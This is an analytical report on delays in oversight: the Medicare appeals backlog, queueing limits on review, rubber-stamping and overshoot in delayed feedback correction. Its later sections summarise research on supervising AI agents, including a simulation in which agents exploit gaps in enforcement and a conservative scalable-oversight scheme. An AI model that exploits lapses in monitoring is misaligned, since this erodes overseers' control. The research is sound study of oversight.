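Multiplying an average q by an average τ can give the wrong estimate of harm even when both averages are right. Suppose an institution is equally likely to be careful, with an error share of 2 per cent and a delay of 20 weeks, or secretive, with 10 per cent and 100 weeks. At 1,000 decisions a week, the averages of 6 per cent and 60 weeks give 3,600 wrongful decisions. The true average is 5,200, because the high error share and the long delay occur together. Nagaraj and Lee give an illustrative example with a larger gap, in which the expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate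 averages. The product can also overestimate the harm, since auditors usually find a large fault sooner than a small one.

Uncertainty about the delay also changes the average harm, even if the average delay stays the same. It raises the average for lasting harms, because harm grows with the square of the delay and a long delay adds more than a short one saves. A delay that is equally likely to be 20 or 100 weeks does 44 per cent more harm on average than a certain delay of 60 weeks. Uncertainty can lower the average when the institution runs out of cases. In the example with 500,000 cases and 20,000 decisions a week, the institution decides every case if the delay is certain to be 100 weeks. If the delay is equally likely to be 10 or 190 weeks, the institution decides 350,000 cases on average, because it decides only 200,000 in 10 weeks.

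## Checking whether reviewers can keep up with the volume

The formulas for accumulated harm treat the delay, τ, as constant at any pace of decisions. In practice, faster decisions bring more appeals, and a tribunal with a fixed staff takes longer to reach each one. If one of those appeals would settle whether the institution's method is lawful, every increase in pace also postpones the correction.

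### When appeals outrun the reviewers

Suppose an institution makes r decisions a week and people appeal against a share p of them. The tribunal then receives pr appeals a week. If it can decide m appeals a week, its backlog grows by pr − m each week whenever pr is greater than m. The ratio pr/m is the tribunal's load, written ρ (rho).

For example, an institution that makes 20,000 decisions a week, with 1 per cent appealed, sends the tribunal 200 cases a week. A tribunal that can decide 220 a week keeps up, working at 91 per cent of its capacity. If the institution doubles its pace, the load rises to 182 per cent of capacity, and after a year about 9,400 people are waiting.

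Before an overloaded tribunal reaches an appeal filed in week t of the overload, it has to decide the prt appeals that came earlier, which takes prt/m weeks. The appeal filed in week t therefore gets its decision in week ρt. In the example, a test case filed in week 20 gets an answer in about week 36. If the errors began with the overload and that answer ends them, τ equals ρt, and the formula for one-off harms becomes

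H = q × h × r × (pr/m) × t.

The pace now counts twice, so doubling it quadruples the harm, as long as the institution doesn't run out of cases.

Little's law gives a quick way to check a tribunal's speed from outside:

open cases = arrival rate × average time from filing to decision.

John Little proved in 1961 that in practically any queue that is stable over the long run, the average time a case stays open equals the average number of open cases divided by the number that arrive each week, whatever order the reviewers work in. A tribunal that receives 200 appeals a week and has 2,000 open therefore takes ten weeks on average to decide one. While a backlog is growing, a better forecast for someone who files today is the number of open cases divided by the number the tribunal decides each week.

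### Why waits lengthen below full load

A tribunal can have enough staff on average and still be slow, because appeals arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. The simplest queue model, known as M/M/1, has one reviewer, random arrivals and case lengths that vary widely around an average. The average time from filing to decision is 1/(m − λ), where λ (lambda) is the arrival rate. For a reviewer who needs one day per case on average, the model gives these figures:

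| Load | Average time from filing to decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | 1 |
| 80% | 5 days | 4 |
| 90% | 10 days | 9 |
| 95% | 20 days | 19 |
| 99% | 100 days | 99 |

Reviewers cannot work on appeals before they are filed, so they cannot use a quiet day to get ahead. They need spare capacity to clear the backlog after a busy spell, and at 99 per cent load they have almost none. If a reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time and the institution speeds up by a tenth, the load rises to 99 per cent and the average time for an appeal rises from 10 days to 100.

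Appeals wait much less time when reviewers share one queue. If ten such reviewers at 90 per cent load each have their own queue, an appeal waits nine days on average before anyone opens it. If they all take cases from the same queue, the average wait is about 0.7 days.

### The Medicare appeals backlog

For years, the American health department, HHS, had a queue of appeals far larger than it could handle, though the queue eventually cleared. A hospital whose Medicare claim is refused can appeal through four levels inside HHS before going to court. Contractors decide the first two. At the third, an administrative law judge considers the case afresh and generally has 90 days to decide it. In *American Hospital Association v. Price*, a federal appeals court ruling on the delays, Wilkins (2017) explained that all four levels together should take less than a year.

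The judges who hear Medicare appeals began to fall behind after Congress extended a programme of recovery audits from six states to the whole country. Private contractors re-examined claims that Medicare had already paid, demanded money back, and kept a share of what they collected. GAO's *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016) found that appeals to the judges rose from 41,733 in fiscal year 2010 to 432,534 in 2014, while their office's budget rose by only 16 per cent. By 2015, HHS said, a year's worth of work was arriving every eight weeks, or about 650 per cent of what the judges could handle.

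Besides the auditors, another cause was that providers had become more willing to appeal. In one quarter, just four equipment suppliers and one state agency filed 51 per cent of the judges' cases. But many appellants had a good case. In 2014 the judges fully reversed the earlier decision in 54 per cent of the appeals they decided on the merits.

The wait itself also harmed hospitals. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from Wilkins, described an Arkansas hospital that could not afford to replace a failing roof over its surgery department. Another hospital, in Vermont, had cut 32 jobs partly because of the delays.

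The counts of pending appeals below come from HHS (2020), and the 2014 count was calculated from the following year's change. The waiting times come from HHS's table of average processing times.

| Fiscal year | Appeals pending at year end | Average wait in cases decided that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 767,422 | 415 days |
| 2015 | 886,418 | 662 days |
| 2016 | 675,530 | 877 days |
| 2017 | 578,683 | 1,109 days |
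| 2018 | 417,198 | 1,194 days |
| 2019 | 292,517 | 1,372 days |

The average wait kept rising until 2020, when it reached 1,430 days, although the backlog had been shrinking since 2015. The average counts only decided cases, so it rose as judges decided the oldest appeals. While the backlog was large, the same average understated the problem. In June 2017, 607,402 appeals were pending and the judges could decide about 90,000 a year. At that rate, a new appellant faced a wait of nearly seven years, while the official average for that year was three years.

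#### How long clearing should have taken

A backlog of B cases takes B/(m − λ) to clear. In 2018 HHS expected to raise the judges' capacity from 85,000 appeals a year to nearly 188,000, according to Porter (2018), in *Medicare to Eliminate Appeals Backlog Within 4 Years, HHS Tells Judge*. With no new appeals at all, the 886,418 pending in 2015 would have taken 10.4 years at the old capacity and 4.7 at the new one. For the 426,594 that HHS projected for the end of fiscal year 2018, the time depends heavily on how many new appeals arrive:

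| New appeals a year | At 85,000 decisions a year | At 188,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 42,000 | 9.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 100,000 | Never | 4.8 years |
| 235,543, as in 2015 | Never | Never |

Even with more than twice the capacity, the judges would have kept falling behind if appeals had continued to arrive at the 2015 rate.

#### What cleared it

HHS first reduced the backlog through settlements, offering hospitals 68 per cent of the payable amount on certain refused claims if they withdrew their appeals. According to HHS's figures, hospital settlements removed 246,243 appeals in fiscal year 2016, when the backlog fell by 210,888, so without them it would have grown by about 35,000. In 2017, they removed 91,401 appeals, and the backlog fell by 96,847. The settlements closed appeals without anyone deciding whether the claims were valid, so presumably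 some hospitals received money for bad claims and others gave up about a third of what Medicare owed them.

Fewer disputes also arrived. HHS stopped the auditors from reviewing most short hospital stays, and much of the programme was idle while HHS negotiated new contracts. Pending appeals from the audits fell from 437,524 in September 2015 to 15 in March 2023, according to the American Hospital Association and HHS's *Joint Status Report* (2023). By then, about 42,000 new appeals of all kinds were arriving each year, a tenth of the 2014 number.

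From 2018, funding was the most important factor in reducing the backlog of Medicare appeals. That March, Congress raised the judges' budget by 70 per cent, to $182.3 million, and HHS planned to hire about 80 more judges and 600 other staff. American Hospital Association (2021) reported that most of the later reduction seemed to come from more decisions, and Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog* calls the money a major reason for the reduction. However, the money arrived about seven years after the surge in appeals began.

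The effect of the court deadlines is the hardest to isolate. The hospitals sued in May 2014, and in 2016 a federal judge ordered HHS to clear the backlog in four years (Boasberg, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2016). The appeals court set that order aside in 2017 because the judge had not first established that HHS could lawfully comply. In 2018, with the new money in place, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered HHS to cut the 426,594 appeals by 19 per cent by the end of fiscal year 2019, 49 per cent by the end of 2020 and 75 per cent by the end of 2021, and to eliminate the backlog by the end of 2022 (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2018).

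These targets were HHS's own projections, so the order probably did more to prevent backsliding than to speed up the work. The backlog had also halved from its peak before the court issued the order, though the lawsuit may have added pressure earlier. HHS cut the backlog by 31 per cent, beating the first target. The American Hospital Association reported that 19,802 appeals remained in September 2022 and that HHS said it was unlikely to reach zero on time. By the end of March 2023, 663 remained.

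That last figure slightly overstates the recovery because it counts only appeals older than 90 days, whereas the starting figure seems to cover everything pending. It also treats each appeal as one item, although 58 of the 663 were "big box" appeals, which combine at least 30 claims and sometimes thousands. Still, the recovery has lasted, with an average wait of 69 days in fiscal year 2026. That is good news for anyone appealing a refusal under WISeR, since those appeals go through the same system.

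### Complaints written with AI

In 2014 Medicare refused 128 million claims, and the judges received about one appeal for every 300 refusals. The share is low partly because appealing takes effort, and AI removes much of that effort. Fight Health Insurance, which the programmer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts appeals against insurers' refusals. Objector, a British service that the Guardian reported on in November 2025, uses AI to find grounds for objecting to planning applications and then writes the objections.

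A small increase in the share of people who appeal can give a tribunal more cases than it can handle, even if the institution's decisions stay the same. If one Medicare refusal in 100 had reached a judge in 2014, there would have been 1.28 million appeals, nearly seven times the expanded capacity. The share can also rise quickly without AI. Providers appealed 2.5 per cent of refused claims for hospital and other inpatient care in 2011 and 5.2 per cent in 2013, according to HHS figures cited by GAO.

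AI-written complaints can also take longer to review, since they are often long and may cite legal cases that do not exist. For a reviewer at 90 per cent load, spending 10 per cent more time on each complaint has much the same effect as receiving 10 per cent more complaints.

Complaints written with AI can still be legitimate. Many people never challenge a wrongful decision because they cannot write a convincing letter, and hearing from more of them may help detect errors sooner. But when the institution and the people it affects both use AI, the reviewers may be the only ones still working at the old speed. A tribunal can reduce the amount they have to read by asking for the disputed facts and the evidence on a short form. It should also track appeals per 1,000 decisions and minutes per appeal, because an increase in either can add to the reviewers' workload even if the institution makes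 decisions at the same rate.

### Human review of every decision

An institution may promise that a person will check each automated decision so that fewer errors reach a tribunal. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They accept the software's mistakes and override its correct decisions. Green also argues that promising human oversight does harm because it makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts blame to the staff who operate them.

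Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer checking software that is right 99 times out of 100 is in a similar position, although reading a case file is a different task from searching an image.

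Volume is the other reason the protection disappears, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warned, and a simple model shows how. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for review, 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, and a reviewer needs one minute to open a file. After t more minutes, the chance that the reviewer has spotted any error in it is 1 − exp(−t/10).

| Decisions a week | Time per decision | Wrongful decisions | Errors caught |
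|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 minutes | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 50 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 100 | 18 |
| 4,000 | 90 seconds | 200 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 18 seconds | 1,000 | 0 |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern will be similar wherever a team of fixed size has to read everything. Past a certain volume, the team catches fewer errors in total, even though there are more to find. Giving each of the 20,000 decisions 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours a week, or about 167 people reviewing for 30 hours each.

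#### Signs of rubber-stamping

Time per case is the easiest sign to check, because most case-handling software records it. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. Even if the refusals were justified, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature did not show that the doctor had considered the case.

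The rate at which reviewers change decisions is harder to interpret. A rate of 0.2 per cent could mean that the software makes few errors or that reviewers are not checking its decisions. The random audits described earlier can show which is true. If auditors find that 5 per cent of the software's decisions were wrong before review, reviewers who change 0.2 per cent are catching at most one error in 25.

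A large gap in reversal rates between levels of appeal is also a reason to look more closely. In 2014 Medicare's second-level contractors fully reversed 19 per cent of the decisions they reviewed on the merits, while the judges above them reversed 54 per cent. The gap may not reflect carelessness by the contractors, because the judges held hearings, sometimes accepted new evidence, could depart from some Medicare guidance, and saw only the cases that providers chose to take further.

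#### When human review works

People sometimes catch the software's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had their own information from the call and family records, and in most cases they were free to disagree.

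The order of work also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people liked them less. An institution under pressure to work faster may want to drop them for that reason.

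Human review is worth relying on when reviewers have information the software lacks, enough time to use it, and permission to disagree without harming their own performance figures. An institution can test for these conditions by slipping some decisions it knows are wrong into the ordinary workload and counting how many of them the reviewers stop. Seeing errors more often may also help reviewers stay alert. Green would require the institution to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the software. That seems right, since the test requires few resources and the institution controls the data.

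### Ways to relieve the queue

Hiring more reviewers is the most dependable remedy, but it is slow and expensive. At full capacity, the judges' new budget came to about $970 per Medicare appeal. Existing teams had already roughly doubled their output since 2009, to about 1,000 appeals per team a year, and HHS warned that going faster would sacrifice quality. Extra capacity at one level can also overload the next. GAO reported that a tenth of the judges' decisions went on to the fourth level, which could handle about 2,680 appeals a year. At that rate, 188,000 decisions would lead to 18,800 appeals at the fourth level.

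When disputes share a cause, deciding a test case for the whole group takes much less work than deciding each one separately. Medicare did this badly. A patient who needs oxygen equipment for a year can generate twelve monthly claims, twelve refusals and twelve appeals, and GAO found that winning the first appeal generally did not settle the others. HHS let appellants have a judge decide a random sample of their claims and apply the result to the rest, but after a year only one appellant, with 405 appeals, had accepted. A voluntary scheme may attract few people, so a tribunal probably needs the power to group cases itself. Grouping works well when the dispute is over a faulty rule, such as Robodebt's averaging, but poorly when each case depends on a patient's condition.

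Charging the institution for reversed decisions gives it a reason to make fewer errors. The hospitals asked the court to make HHS penalise auditors whose refusals the judges often overturned. According to Porter, HHS replied that this would be illegal and could make the audit programme unviable, and that only 1.4 per cent of new appeals in 2018 came from the audits. That figure is a good argument against using penalties to clear an old backlog, but it doesn't show that penalties would have failed in 2010.

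A charge for each reversed decision must be large, because most wrongful decisions never reach a reviewer. Suppose an insurer gains £100 from each wrongful refusal that stands, 5 per cent of wrongly refused patients appeal, and half of them win. Only one wrongful refusal in 40 is reversed, and the insurer gains £3,900 from the other 39, so the charge must exceed £3,900 to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. A charge based on the error rate in a random audit could be much smaller and would not depend on who appeals.

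The hospitals also proposed that providers win automatically if their appeals had waited more than a year for a hearing. HHS objected that this would encourage hopeless appeals, and Boasberg refused an automatic rule because he shared that concern. The objection is weaker for an individual who has lost a benefit than for a company that files thousands of appeals.

AI can help reviewers by grouping similar appeals, finding the relevant pages and checking citations. Near full load, a modest gain in speed shortens the wait a lot. If the one-case-a-day reviewer at 95 per cent load works 30 per cent faster, the average time from filing to decision falls from 20 days to about three. But at Medicare's worst load of about 650 per cent, five appeals would still have arrived for each one decided, even with the same gain. Reviewers may come to trust an AI assistant as uncritically as they trusted the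 original software, particularly if both use similar models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Testing reviewers with known errors, with and without the assistant, would show whether the extra speed reduces accuracy. It makes sense to do this before considering a fully automated overseer.

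## Checking whether late corrections will overshoot

A late correction can itself do harm. A regulator working from months-old figures may keep tightening its demands after the problem has gone, push the institution too far the other way, and then have to undo the correction.

A shower with a long pipe has the same problem. Someone finds the water cold and turns the tap towards hot, but the hotter water takes ten seconds to arrive. The water still feels cold, so they turn the tap further. Then scalding water arrives, and they turn the tap too far back for the same reason. They could avoid this by turning the tap a little and then waiting ten seconds, or by having a shorter pipe.

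Engineers use the term feedback when the measured result guides the next adjustment. Thermostats and autopilots depend on it, but Åström (2020) lists instability among feedback's drawbacks in *Feedback Fundamentals*. Whether the swings caused by overshooting die out depends on the strength of the correction multiplied by its delay.

### The delay equation

Suppose a regulator wants an insurer to refuse 10 per cent of requests, and the insurer has been refusing 20 per cent for some time. Call the deviation from the target x, so x starts at 10 percentage points. The regulator removes a fraction b of the deviation it observes per month, but it responds to the deviation as it was a time τ ago. The simplest equation for this is

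x′(t) = −b x(t − τ),

where x′(t) is the rate at which the deviation is changing now. Here τ runs from a change in the insurer's refusals to the moment the regulator's response to that change takes effect. It still consists of detection, ruling and compliance time, but the regulator goes through them repeatedly.

Let b be 0.5 per month and τ two months. For the first two months the regulator responds to the original ten-point excess, so refusals fall by five points a month and reach the target at the end of month two. But the regulator's figures are two months old and show the excess shrinking during months three and four, so it keeps demanding cuts. By the end of month four the insurer refuses 5 per cent of requests and is approving some that it should refuse. Refusals then rise again, reaching about 12.4 per cent in the ninth month before falling back.

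A little algebra shows when this overshoot happens. In a smooth return, the deviation shrinks at some constant rate s, so x(t) is proportional to exp(−st), and a time τ earlier it was exp(sτ) times larger. Putting this into the equation gives s = b exp(sτ), which rearranges to

bτ = sτ × exp(−sτ).

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, or about 0.37, when sτ is 1. If bτ is greater than that, no rate s satisfies the equation, and the deviation has to cross the target.

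At the limit for growing swings, the cycle neither fades nor grows. This happens when the corrector's information is exactly a quarter of a cycle old. The corrector then sees the largest deviation just as the real deviation passes through zero, so it pushes hardest when it should not push at all and carries the process as far past the target as it was before. For a cycle x(t) = cos(ωt), a quarter-cycle delay means ωτ = π/2, and the two sides of the equation match only if ω = b. The limit is therefore bτ = π/2, or about 1.57, and one full swing takes 4τ. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) derives the same limit and proves that swings grow beyond it.

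A corrector that removes half the deviation per month therefore overshoots once its response is more than 0.74 months late, and it destabilises the process beyond 3.1 months:

| Delay | bτ | What happens | Length of a full swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 0.25 | Smooth return | No swing |
| 1 month | 0.5 | Overshoots by about 4% of the original deviation, then settles | 8 months |
| 2 months | 1 | Each swing is about half the size of the last | 9 months |
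| 3.1 months | 1.57 | Swings stay the same size | 12.6 months |
| 4 months | 2 | Each swing is about 38% larger than the last | 15 months |

In practice the swings stop growing when they reach some limit, since an insurer cannot refuse fewer than none of its requests.

A designer should keep bτ well below 1.57. MIT course notes on control give a rule of thumb that the delay multiplied by the "crossover frequency", which is b in this equation, should be under 1 and preferably under 0.6. At 0.6, the overshoot is about 12 per cent of the original deviation, which many institutions could tolerate. For the regulator that removes half the deviation per month, keeping bτ to 0.6 or less means a delay of no more than 1.2 months.

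A corrector that cannot get fresher figures can respond more gently. Halving b doubles every delay in the table but slows the return to the target. The corrector can also keep a record of the corrections it has ordered that do not yet show in its figures. At the end of month two, the regulator in the example had obtained ten points of cuts that were missing from its figures. If it had subtracted them from the ten-point excess it observed, it would have found that no further cuts were needed.

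### Problems that grow by themselves

Some problems get worse unless someone acts. A method of defrauding a benefits agency spreads as more people learn it. Errors can also reinforce themselves when a model learns from its own effects, since Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, warn that populations may come to resemble what biased models predict. If the problem grows at a rate g, the equation becomes

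x′(t) = g x(t) − b x(t − τ).

The corrector's response strength b must now be greater than g, or the problem outgrows the correction, but b must also be small enough to avoid growing swings. At that upper limit, swings stay the same size, which requires g = b cos(ωτ) and ω = b sin(ωτ). Dividing the first equation by the second gives gτ = ωτ/tan(ωτ), which is always less than 1 for such a swing. As gτ approaches 1, the upper limit on b falls to meet the lower one. Simple proportional correction can therefore stabilise the problem only if gτ is below 1. Since the problem doubles in a time of 0.69/g, the delay must be less than 1.44 doubling times.

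For a problem that doubles every three months, g is 0.23 per month, and the range of usable responses narrows quickly:

| Delay | Response strengths that work, per month |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.23 to 1.43 |
| 2 months | 0.23 to 0.65 |
| 4 months | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| 4.3 months or more | None |

With a four-month delay, the problem grows if the regulator's response is slightly too weak and swings ever more widely if the response is slightly too strong. No real regulator could set its response precisely enough to avoid both.

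A more sophisticated corrector can estimate how large the problem has become since its last figures and respond to that estimate. In theory this works for any delay, provided that the corrector knows both the delay and the growth rate. But the performance of any linear corrector is limited. If its measurement errors rise and fall over time, then for at least one frequency the real problem will swing by at least exp(gτ) times the size of the error. The problem also grows by a factor of exp(gτ) during the delay if nobody acts, so this factor is 2 for a delay of one doubling time and 8 for a delay of three. Lecture slides from Lund University's control department, Automatic Control LTH (2019), cover limits of this kind and their proofs.

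In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) explains a closely related limit using a broomstick balanced on one hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, but the person's reaction time is the same for both. Sensitivity measures how much the control loop magnifies disturbances, and its lowest achievable value rises exponentially with the stick's rate of fall divided by the range of frequencies over which the person can respond reliably. For a human hand, that range extends to about two cycles a second, and balancing gets much harder once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

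Stein also describes how feedback that reduces disturbances at some frequencies has to magnify them at others. For a stable process, the gains and losses balance exactly on a logarithmic scale. For a problem that grows by itself, the losses are larger. A regulator that suppresses slow drift in an insurer's refusal rate should therefore expect somewhat larger short-term fluctuations.

When a central corrector is too slow for a growing problem, a faster one nearby may be able to contain it. In *Controlling Smart Matter*, Hogg and Huberman (2018) studied a chain of elements that would buckle without constant correction. They found that a hierarchy, which passes summaries up to managers, was a reasonable compromise between fast local responses and complete central information, even with delays. Institutions face legal and budget constraints that a material does not, but the result is a reason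 to give a local supervisor some power to act while a regulator gathers information from the wider system.

### Lags in economic policy

Economists met this problem when governments began trying to smooth out booms and recessions. In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), A. W. Phillips modelled a government that changes its spending in response to a shortfall in output. If spending responds only in proportion to the current shortfall, part of the shortfall remains. Responding to the accumulated shortfall as well can remove the rest, but it tends to make output swing. In a 1957 article, Phillips used electronic simulations to show that the results depended heavily on the length and shape of the delays, and that a policy that steadied the economy with short delays could make it fluctuate with longer ones.

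Milton Friedman, whose three delays in economic policy correspond roughly to the stages of oversight latency, made a more general argument in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1953). Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of national income without the policy, σ₂ the standard deviation of the policy's own effects, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of income with the policy is

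σ₁² + σ₂² + 2rσ₁σ₂.

The policy reduces fluctuations only if r is below −σ₂/(2σ₁). A policy whose effects are as large as the original fluctuations therefore needs a correlation below −0.5 to reduce them. If its timing is random, so that r is zero, it doubles the variance.

For a regular cycle, this condition gives a maximum delay. Suppose the economy completes a cycle every four years and the policy is a mirror image of that cycle, but late. A policy as strong as the cycle helps only if it is less than eight months late. A policy half as strong can be about ten months late and still help. Beyond twelve months, a policy of any strength makes the fluctuations worse. As in the delay equation, a corrector with old information does better with a weaker response, although here the cycle would happen even without the corrector.

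These delays are only illustrative, because real economic cycles are irregular and governments can forecast them to some extent. A corrector with records of its own interventions can still use Friedman's condition, since applying it requires only knowing the size and timing of their effects.

### A pandemic with old figures

*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) models a government that tightens and relaxes restrictions to hold new infections at a chosen level. The government responds late because people get tested days after catching the virus and new rules take time to have an effect. Small deviations from the chosen level follow the delay equation, with b replaced by γ, where 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. The critical delay is therefore π/(2γ). In the paper's example, people are infectious for eight days on average,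 so control becomes unstable once the delay exceeds 12.6 days. Infections return smoothly to the chosen level only if the delay is under three days.

The analysis also covers delays that vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common, the system is always stable near its target because some of the information is always fresh. Adding a fixed delay to the exponential one can bring the instability back. In the example, the longest fixed delay the government could have without making the system unstable is between 8 and 12.6 days, depending on how widely the variable part of the delay is spread. The average delay is therefore not enough to judge stability. A regulator that gets a few figures every day is in a better position than one that gets them all in a quarterly report, even if the average age of the figures is the same.

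Whether a correction overshoots also depends on what is measured. Hospital admissions are easier to count than infections and are less noisy, but they come later. Galante and colleagues found that restrictions tied to the number of people in hospital were always stable near the target, whereas restrictions tied to intensive care, which patients reach later, became unstable if the government reacted too sharply. An institution faces a similar choice between complaints, which arrive early but are unreliable, and appeal decisions, which are more reliable but may arrive years later.

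This mathematical model covers only small deviations and assumes that the number of people who can still catch the virus barely changes. It shows that the delay could have caused waves of infection but doesn't establish that it did.

### Simulated agents under a slow authority

The pandemic model treats the people being controlled as passive. In Itkin's model, those under supervision change their behaviour when they think they can get away with more, which makes it closer to the regulation of companies or AI agents. The "institution" in his model is what this report calls a corrector.

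A fraction x of a population behaves in a "radical" way, meaning that it takes more freedom than the institution allows. Radical behaviour brings an advantage a over conforming, but costs C if the institution punishes it. The probability of punishment, p, depends on how common radical behaviour was a time τ ago:

x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C p(x(t − τ))].

The probability follows an S-shaped curve that is low when radical behaviour is rare and rises around a threshold, and k sets how sharply it rises. Radical behaviour settles at the level x* where the expected punishment, C p(x*), equals the advantage. Without a delay, that level is always stable.

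With a delay, small deviations from x* follow the delay equation, with

b = k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C).

The critical delay is π/(2b). With a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and a threshold of 0.72, the population settles at about 63 per cent radical behaviour and the critical delay is 0.47 time units. Doubling the sharpness k to 20 cuts the critical delay to about 0.25. An institution that ignores a problem up to some threshold and then cracks down therefore needs faster information than one that responds gradually. Itkin also proves that just beyond the critical delay the population settles into swings of limited size, which start small and grow with the delay.

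He then simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and the institution punished agents according to an alarm level from several steps earlier. Itkin compared three kinds of agent:

- Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities and ignored the alarm.
- Reactive agents responded only to the latest alarm level they could see, and became more radical when it was low.
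- Learning agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how well each action has paid off in each situation.

The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway":

| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

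"Runaway" here means that radical behaviour rose above 40 per cent of the population at some point in the second half of the run. The swings stayed bounded, and the average level in that half did not exceed 30 per cent in any of these runs.

With reactive agents, 90 per cent of runs were stable at a delay of two steps, but 62 per cent ended in runaway at three steps. These agents all became more radical when the alarm was low, and the next peak was already under way by the time the punishment arrived. Learning agents were slower to exploit a quiet period because they remembered earlier punishments. Fixed agents couldn't cause swings because they did not respond to the institution.

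Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay. The comparison supports this at delays of four steps or more, but with no delay the learning agents did worse than the reactive ones, and only about 42 per cent of the learning agents' runs were fully stable. The percentages also depend on how he defines a runaway. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 per cent lowers the figure for reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps from 96 to 64 per cent, although the three kinds of agent stay in the same order.

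Sharper punishment made runaway more common in the simulation, as the equation predicts. At a delay of 15 steps, raising k from 3 to 40 increased runaway among learning agents from 16 to 64 per cent. Itkin also tried a regulator that learned how hard to punish. Runaway fell from 32 to 20 per cent, but milder swings became more common, and with 50 runs the difference could be due to chance.

Itkin did not fit the simulation to a real institution. The agents' rewards are invented and a step does not correspond to a day or a month, so a regulator cannot use the table to find a safe delay. He also cites Iijima (2012) on a class of models in which delay never destabilises the population. The simulation is good evidence that delay alone can cause swings when those under supervision react quickly to a lapse in enforcement, but it cannot show how often this happens.

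### When a safe fallback limits the damage

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a paper on supervising AI, describes a corrector for which a long delay does little lasting damage to the average outcome. This result seems to contradict all of the above.

In their method, an AI agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe baseline such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score the proposals, and the system penalises each action according to how far its scores differ from those of the baseline. A number λ sets the weight of the penalty. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

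new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the average loss that the designer will accept and η is the step size. A harmful action makes the system more cautious, and a harmless one makes it slightly less so. Above some level, which they write as λ̄, the system always chooses the baseline.

Suppose the system learns about each loss at most D rounds late. Overman and Bayati prove that after round t, counting from zero, the average loss is at most

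α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. The delay adds only D/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If the delay is 50 rounds, it adds at most 5 percentage points to the average after 1,000 rounds and half a point after 10,000. The guarantee needs no assumptions about how situations arise, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

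The proof works because the baseline does no harm. When news of old losses arrives late, λ may rise much further than necessary, and the system may fall back on the baseline for a long time. This overshoot makes the system less useful, but the theorem does not account for usefulness. In the insurer example, by contrast, errors in both directions do harm, because refusing too few requests means paying for useless or dangerous treatment, and refusing too many denies people care.

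The guarantee is also weaker for a fast institution than it looks, because D counts decisions instead of weeks. At 20,000 decisions a week, a delay of 40 weeks makes D 800,000. The delay term allows for up to D additional full losses in total, and D is the decision rate multiplied by the delay, as in the formula for accumulated harm. The term could therefore still add 77 percentage points to the average loss after one year and nearly 8 after ten. The average improves over time because harmless later decisions dilute the early losses, but this doesn't help the people harmed early on.

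Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average. An institution can adapt the method only if it has a fallback that is close to harmless. Pausing debt recovery while someone checks the debts probably qualifies, because the agency can collect the money later. Suspending a family's benefit does not qualify, and an insurer that stops approving treatment has no safe fallback.

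### Which institutions form a loop

For many corrections, overshoot isn't a concern. When a court declares a method unlawful and the institution gives it up, the court acts once and has no reason to push further. Robodebt's averaging ended this way, and the damage depended on how many people it had harmed before then. Even a long series of corrections doesn't have to swing back and forth. Congress changed its penalties for crack cocaine several times, but always towards leniency and only after decades.

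The delay equation applies when three conditions hold. First, the corrector adjusts something by degrees, such as a refusal rate or the number of staff. Second, it keeps adjusting in response to new measurements. Third, adjusting too far does harm of its own. Demands for on-time decision letters, like the ones Medicare sent to its WISeR contractors, don't meet the third condition because an early letter harms nobody.

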